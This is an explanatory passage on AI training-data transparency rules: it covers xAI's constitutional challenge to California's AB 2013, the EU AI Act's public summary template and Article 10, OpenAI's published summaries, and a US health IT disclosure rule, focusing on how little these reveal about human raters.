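Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its property without compensation by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company's complaint described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI has nevertheless published a summary that,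 like OpenAI's, names broad groups of data.

The outcome depends largely on what kind of speech a training-data summary is. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that its rule serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California regards the summaries as factual information about a product, which the government can more easily require companies to disclose. It says the information helps people compare systems and judge where biases or limitations might come from. According to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), xAI argued in the lower court that consumers don't care about training data.

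On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The law firm Jones Walker points out that he did not rule that the law is constitutional.

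xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, and developers must still publish their summaries in the meantime.

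Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit where Whitmer and Rashkovich work, filed a brief supporting California, joined by 28 scholars and civil-society groups. The brief calls AB 2013 "the functional equivalent of an ingredient label". The comparison fits the law's purpose but overstates how much the resulting disclosures reveal. American food labels name each ingredient in order of weight, whereas OpenAI's summary describes its training data only in broad categories.

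California's best defence may also limit the law's usefulness. The state says that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. If the judges uphold the law because it requires little, California may struggle later to make companies disclose raters' countries or employers. Whitmer and Rashkovich warn that a victory for xAI would give companies a way to attack other states' AI transparency laws too.

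### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official form. The European Commission published the form on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The form covers every stage of training, including the fine-tuning and alignment stages in which developers use preference data. The amount of detail required depends on the source of the data.

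| Source of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Websites it scraped | The top 10% of domain names, by amount of content |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Users of its products | Which products supplied the data, and which media |
| AI models that produced data or feedback | The models' names, if they are on the market |
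| People hired to label data or give feedback | A narrative description |

The form mentions human feedback only among its "other sources of data", alongside material such as digitised paper documents. A developer ticks a box and writes a description of any length. The developer therefore has to give more specific information about an AI model that judges replies than about people who do the same work. A reader who knows the model's name can at least look for that model's own summary.

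Developers can leave even well-documented preference datasets unnamed. The form counts a public dataset as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text, that the developer used. For a developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion. Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 233,319 comparisons, which would come to about half a billion tokens even if each took up 2,000. It would fall far below the threshold even if the developer used it to shape every reply its chatbot gives.

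In a separate field, companies describe national, regional or demographic features of the data, but only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to report. A company that never asked its raters where they live could omit that information. The form does not require the exact mix of sources, only the total size of each type of data, reported in one of three broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

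These gaps conflict with one of the summary's stated purposes, to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. The Commission gives more attention to copyright holders, and a list of websites helps them learn whether a company used their work. It says it balanced such needs against protecting trade secrets, so the form requires companies to disclose little about private data.

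### OpenAI's European summary

The EU duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries as of 12 January 2026, none from a major developer.

The prospect of fines seems to have encouraged disclosure. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office could check summaries, order corrections and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules call for a summary by the time a model goes on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained these powers. The company met the deadline for its next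 major model.

That later document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is seven pages long and far more informative than the Californian one. It names the company's web crawler and the earlier GPT models that generated synthetic data, and confirms that OpenAI may train on people's use of ChatGPT. Its only two sentences on human work state that OpenAI and its "vendors" create data for many tasks, and that "experienced professionals" helped to create examples of office work. The document doesn't identify the vendors or the professions, or mention ratings.

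OpenAI describes the training data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial coverage of the EU's languages, but this refers to the whole collection and could be true even if every rater worked in English. In the field for demographic features, it says only that the collection "aims to provide" broad coverage of subjects, places and languages. The template plainly requires domain names, but OpenAI instead lists kinds of website, such as patent archives and government resources.

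None of these summaries would let a reader identify the raters' countries, languages or employers. OpenAI's California and GPT-6 Astra documents contain no such details, and the passages Johnston quotes from Anthropic's mention labelling services only as a category. The AI Office could reasonably demand the missing domain names from OpenAI. It would have a weaker case for demanding the raters' countries, because the form may require only a vague description of human work.

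### Article 10 and high-risk systems

Article 10 of the AI Act addresses hidden populations more directly. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and credit. Their training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom customers will use the system. Developers must also consider the geographical and practical setting.

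For a kidney-injury model, that would mean asking whether records that were 94% male suit a hospital where half the patients are women. Article 10 also requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, which would have exposed the use of cost as a proxy label for illness. An assumption about practice patterns would be harder to check, because a developer can compare the sex of patients in two groups much more easily than the habits of their doctors.

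Article 10 regulates the data's quality, but the public may never see the evidence of that quality. Developers write technical documentation for regulators and assessors, recording where the data came from, how they selected it and how people labelled it. Customers receive instructions that include some information about the data and how well the system works for particular groups.

The Article 10 duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices. The start of enforcement for training summaries therefore doesn't mean that Article 10 began at the same time.

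### Source information for American clinicians

In December 2023, the US Department of Health and Human Services completed a rule for makers of certified electronic record systems. From January 2025, the rule required them to give clinicians and other users plain-language information about the predictive models they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including which patients the developer included in the training data or excluded from it, how representative those patients were by characteristics such as race and sex, and how relevant the data were to the place where the model would be used. Other items cover external validation, including who carried it out and on which patients.

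This rule comes closer than either training-summary law to telling users whose lives a model learned from. A nurse looking at a risk score could check whether the developer had trained the model mostly on men. If the rule had existed then, hospitals could also have asked earlier for external tests of the sepsis model that came with their record system. But the rule covers only models that makers of certified systems supply as part of their products, so it doesn't apply to an insurer's own software. It also gives patients no right to see the information.

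The department proposed removing these requirements in December 2025, in a package of cuts to its rules for health software. After a repeal, hospitals would have to negotiate contracts that give them the information. A large hospital group might succeed, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and is less likely to have staff who can test the model on its own patients.

### Contents and reasons

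Orr considers the published summaries too vague even as lists of contents. They don't let readers compare how different systems might affect particular groups, and he likens them to "transparency theater". His complaint that a list of contents omits the reasons behind it also applies to these summaries. For example, companies disclose that they run web crawlers, but not how the crawlers choose pages. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Readers told only that a developer used "public web data" can't see that preference.

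California's law does require developers to give some reasons. They must explain how the datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned or modified them. OpenAI answers that data help its systems understand "human language and the world" and that processing improves performance and accuracy. Any developer could give those answers. Requiring reasons won't satisfy Orr's objection unless somebody can question the answers.

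Developers have understandable reasons to keep the public version short. xAI told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. That argument is somewhat persuasive for expert raters, since a competitor could learn a lot from a list of the specialists a company has hired. Copyright lawsuits also encourage secrecy, and Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data. But neither copyright nor raters' privacy is a good reason to name none of the countries where raters live.

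Regulators can privately request more information than companies publish. The AI Act requires developers, with some exemptions for open-source models, to document where their data came from and how they obtained and selected it, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Officials could use it to examine reasons that a company won't publish, without revealing them to its competitors. A court can also require private disclosure, but a judge may consider the underlying data irrelevant to the dispute, as the order in the nH Predict case shows.

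Private access would do little for a user who wants to know who rated a chatbot's answers, and the Commission's notice is mainly about whether companies fill in the form correctly. But private access could make short public statements more trustworthy. If a developer wrote that most of its ratings came from Kenya and the Philippines, the AI Office could ask for records supporting the claim, and the public would not need to see them.
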